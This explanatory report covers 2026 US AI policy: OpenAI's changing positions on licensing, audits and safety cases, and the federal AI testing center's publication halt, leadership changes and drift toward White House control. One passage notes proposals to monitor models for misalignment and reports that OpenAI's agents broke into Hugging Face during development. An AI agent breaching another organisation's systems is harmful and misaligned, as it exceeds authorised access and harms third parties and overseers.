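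In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) replies for OpenAI that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and should not burden startups or researchers far behind them. Lehane adds that these laboratories now largely write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. Both points are fair if Congress sets the threshold well, but they do not explain why OpenAI should be trusted on whether the government may stop a release, the question where its interest is strongest. Anthropic's proposal is evidence that a company can favor a government veto and still expect to do business, though Anthropic too is large enough to bear the cost of approvals.

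### From licensing in 2023 to "gates" in 2026

Altman once supported the kind of approval he opposed in June 2026. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release. The 2026 blueprint includes tests and audits, but it does not include licensing or require developers to pass the tests.

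In March 2025, Axios (2025) described a shift among top AI companies from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was leading, and Altman could reject a heavy-handed system while accepting a light one. But he did not defend there the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier.

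The June 2026 blueprint therefore moved OpenAI partway back, toward compulsory tests but not licenses. In July Lehane repeated that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models, and he told states not to conduct highly technical reviews. He was less definite about the center than the blueprint was. He wanted Congress to consider carefully how the center should work with the rest of government and "what role it should play at ..."

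On September 9 Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He argued that OpenAI's voluntary commitments were no longer enough because AI was already speeding up parts of AI research. He also asked for rules requiring developers to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behavior that violates what people intended or the limits they set. Companies would have to give prompt written notice to any organization whose security a model had breached during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

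OpenAI also became more willing to support state action while it waited. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. The company still preferred that such assessments be done under federal law. Lehane acknowledged that it had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

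Lehane's post does not support the suggestion in some coverage that OpenAI had gone further and accepted a barrier to release. Stanciuc, for example, listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the things OpenAI wanted from Congress. The post uses the word "gate" once, for a check that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before "broader internal deployment", and Lehane did not ask Congress to impose that check on anyone.

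On federal policy, Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint, which rules out giving the center power "to approve or block deployments". So OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules did not include a government veto. The word "gate" does not by itself imply a veto, because Khan uses it for the blueprint's own evaluation, which a developer must undergo but cannot fail.

One passage in the September post comes close to proposing a veto. Lehane wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If such a bar were binding and an official decided whether a company had met it, the official could halt a model before it was built, which would be a stronger power than blocking its release. But Lehane did not say whether the bars should be binding or who would apply them, and he also described slowing down as something OpenAI would choose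 to do itself.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that on September 14 Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI would not wait for one. The company had begun to write safety cases, documented arguments that a project is safe enough to go ahead, before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly. This check comes earlier than any pre-release test, but OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

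OpenAI also backed work in Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. On September 15 Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. The blueprint had recommended yearly audits in June, so the new step was supporting them in a bill. Auditors under the bill would examine a developer's precautions, and OpenAI could support the audits without giving the center, or anyone else in government, a veto over its next model.

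## Who directs the center and who sees its results

The center cannot block a model's release, so its influence depends on who sees its findings. White House officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, though it has since published more evaluations of Chinese models. It lost two directors between April and July, and by autumn some of its senior officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

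### The path of a finding

The developer is usually the first outsider to see a result. It can keep the result private or describe it in the model's system card, which sets out the model's abilities and risks at launch. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered but none from the center. The cards don't show whether the center found nothing new or the companies left its findings out.

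Other agencies see some results too, especially when their specialists helped with a test. Before releasing a result that includes classified information, the center generally needs permission from the agency that classified the information. Under the June 2026 executive order, as the Office of Senator Budd noted, the director of the NSA decides when to share the new classified assessments of models' hacking ability with developers and researchers, so a company may not learn how its own model performed.

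The center's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. Any of the three could delay a report. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing it, but NIST has not explained who reviewed it during that time. White House officials have less formal control over these reports, but they can usually get what they want because the president can dismiss the secretary.

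A finding that reaches the White House may still have little effect there. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced it offline in June, and the center's director was briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people close to Trump, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks.

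Congress mostly depends on what the administration chooses to send it. Members can ask questions in letters and at hearings, but only a subpoena compels an answer, and the minority party normally cannot issue one alone.

The public is the last to get information about the center's work and can lose access to information it already had. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Consistent with that report, NIST's list of the center's news in early December still included the May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the agreements.

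Freedom of information requests are slow and may fail. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The dispute concerns the framework, not the center's test results, but anyone seeking those results could expect similar resistance.

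### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on June 9, 2026, six days after Altman's visit to Washington. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the June executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

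White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success."

The Journal connected the halt to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. Some officials thought the executive order assigned work the center was already doing to a new group, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said the order showed signs of "ongoing politicking" over which agencies would lead. Concern about misuse could justify withholding some results on American models, but it is a weaker reason to withhold results on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

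In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not ask who had ordered the halt, and he set no deadline for a reply. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the request sound firmer than the letter did.

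The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Budd's letter. Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. There is no evidence that Budd's letter caused either publication.

In an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for the specific justification for removing the center's directors, deleting the information about its agreements and blocking its reports (Khanna, 2026). He wanted answers by September 1. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because he had seen reports that it no longer published such findings.

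The assessment of Kimi K3 partly supports Khanna's concern. It covers only hacking, whereas the center's December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model also measured agreement with Communist Party talking points. Lack of time is a likelier reason for the omission than protecting American companies, since the assessment came out a week after the model and the omitted results might have embarrassed a Chinese company.

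Neither Lutnick nor the White House appears to have answered the letters publicly by early December. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer the specific questions and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The center still publishes some research, although ABC News, which carried the Associated Press story on November 8, reported that it had "stopped publishing its research". By then, NIST's list included items on three Chinese models released since the halt: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The center has also published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and its draft guidance on uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

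The list includes no evaluation of an American model since the halt, but the center's last reports devoted to American models date from late 2024, so the halt cannot explain most of the gap. American models still appear in the center's reports as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 assessment named them and gave their scores, while the written findings on Kimi K3 refer only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The halt may never have covered Chinese models, or the administration may have lifted it for them. The center can evidently still publish on foreign models, but it is unclear whether it could publish a critical report on an American one.

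### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some results should stay secret, at least for a while. If a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, publishing the details before the maker has fixed it would help attackers. A detailed account of what a model got right about a biological weapon could be dangerous for much longer. The center also has to protect its private test questions. Companies that voluntarily share unreleased models might stop if the center disclosed their trade secrets.

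These reasons apply much less to overall scores. The Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. It does not give the commands the model used, so attackers learned little of practical use. It came out four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so security teams could learn beforehand that such attacks were possible.

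Keeping test results secret also protects less when the model is public. A foreign government can download GLM-5.2 and run its own tests, and AISI, the British institute, has published results of hacking tests on both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased American model, and thieves could learn from a public report that it was worth stealing. The center could avoid much of that risk by publishing its results after the model's release, as it did in 2024.

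Unnecessary secrecy harms outside users. A hospital choosing between two American models has to rely largely on the developers' own claims about their safeguards, even if the center has tested both. A small software company might leave a weakness in its product that the center has already seen elsewhere. State officials, who have no access to unreleased models, may write rules for dangers that the center's tests have shown to be minor, or miss more serious ones.

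Publication also lets outsiders find problems in the center's work and ask about them. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench in the center's own published assessment, but 24% in the published joint assessment of Kimi K3. The difference is small and may come from a change in the setup.

The halt also makes it harder to argue for a larger budget. In its request, the administration measures the center's output partly by the number of evaluations it publishes. Members of Congress could receive private briefings, but they would struggle to tell voters or skeptical colleagues what the extra money had bought.

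### Three directors in four months

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center in April 2026. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose Fall, but Khanna and Transformer describe Burns as four days into the job.

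A Commerce official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove Burns, and that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". That explanation for the removal is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

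Fall resigned on July 20. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department confirmed his departure to several outlets, including MeriTalk, but gave no details about the circumstances. A spokesperson for Trump declined to comment (Quartz, 2026). Khanna's letter refers to press reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men, but the department has never described Fall's departure that way.

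An unnamed Commerce official gave a gentler account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that NIST director Arvind Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department's April statement called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention that the appointment was temporary. Raman took office only on June 30, so if the official's account is right, he started looking for Fall's successor almost immediately.

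Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It still had not announced one almost sixteen weeks later, when ABC News published the Associated Press story.

Burns's dismissal may also discourage good candidates. The people who know frontier models best have usually worked for one of a few companies, and any of those companies could get into a dispute with the White House. A candidate from OpenAI or Google would have to consider whether such a dispute could end the job, even if it had nothing to do with the center.

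### The move toward the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that Lutnick himself had asked the White House's Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around the time Burns lost the job. Under the plan reported in October, three senior officials would move from the center to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

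In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Citing two former government officials, it said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. This could be a later stage of the same plan or a substitute for it.

Much of this history comes from people who would not give their names.

| Event in 2026 | On record | From press accounts, mostly with unnamed sources |
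|---|---|---|
| Removal of Burns, April | Commerce named Fall as the next director | The White House intervened, partly because of Burns's work at Anthropic |
| Invitation to help manage the center, about April | Nothing | Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross |
| Halt in publication, June | A general statement about many agencies contributing | Officials including Cairncross ordered a pause |
| Departure of Fall, July | Commerce confirmed it without giving a reason | The appointment was always temporary |
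| Transfer of three officials, October | Nothing | They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| Informal reporting, by November | Nothing | The center's officials were to report to a White House office |

A Commerce official, a White House official and two former officials described a move toward the White House, and they probably had different reasons for talking. Their accounts make some shift likely, though the details remain uncertain. Budd addressed his letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick, which also suggests that he thought the two of them could decide what the center published.

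NIST's page still describes a smaller role for the White House. It lists Kratsios's office among the bodies the center coordinates with, but does not mention Cairncross's office or any duty to report to either. The center's staff may therefore take instructions from an acting director who runs NIST, the commerce secretary above him and, informally, two White House officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also coordinates AI policy across the government. It's not clear whose view would prevail if these people disagreed about whether to release a report.

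### Independence or influence

The center is part of a department whose head the president appoints, so it was never legally independent, although ABC News called it an "independent division". But NIST is a scientific agency, and its managers stand between the testers and the president's advisers. If the center reports directly to the White House, the officials who decide how to respond to a dangerous model will also supervise the people who judge how dangerous it is. Those officials could drop an awkward test from the schedule or keep asking for more work on an unwelcome result, and outsiders might never know.

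Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. Pressure could also work against a company, and given the administration's dispute with Anthropic, readers might suspect political motives behind a harsh report on a Claude model even if the testing was sound.

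No public evidence shows that anyone has changed any of the center's findings. The evidence for political interference concerns who runs the center and what it may publish. That is still serious, because an official could mislead the public by releasing only the reports that favor American companies, without altering any scores.

The other side argues that the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. In June, the center's tests apparently had little effect on the decisions about Anthropic's models, which gives this argument some support. A tester who reports to Cairncross might be heard before the next such decision. But if Lutnick's invitation dates from April, Cairncross and Kratsios may already have been helping to manage the center in June, and its tests still had little influence.

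The center's standing may have improved since then. The June order did not mention it, but by October Reuters described it as having a role in the government's unpublished framework for testing models before deployment. The size of that role is unclear.

On July 22, Kratsios told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said it needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. The article quotes no funding figure from him, but Representative Obernolte told him that the center would probably need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios's support did not clearly go beyond the administration's existing budget request.

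The executive branch has found the center some money outside the regular budget. Transformer reported a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. That brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. There is no evidence that closer ties to the White House produced the loan. A loan is also a poor way to pay for permanent staff.

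Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning the public about a profitable American product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and computers that would help with testing. But the president can fire the energy secretary too, so moving the center there would not protect its findings from the White House.

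A publication rule would do more. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's launch, unless a named official gave the relevant committees written reasons for withholding it. The White House could still manage the center closely and keep dangerous details secret, but it could no longer withhold a whole report without telling Congress who decided this and why.
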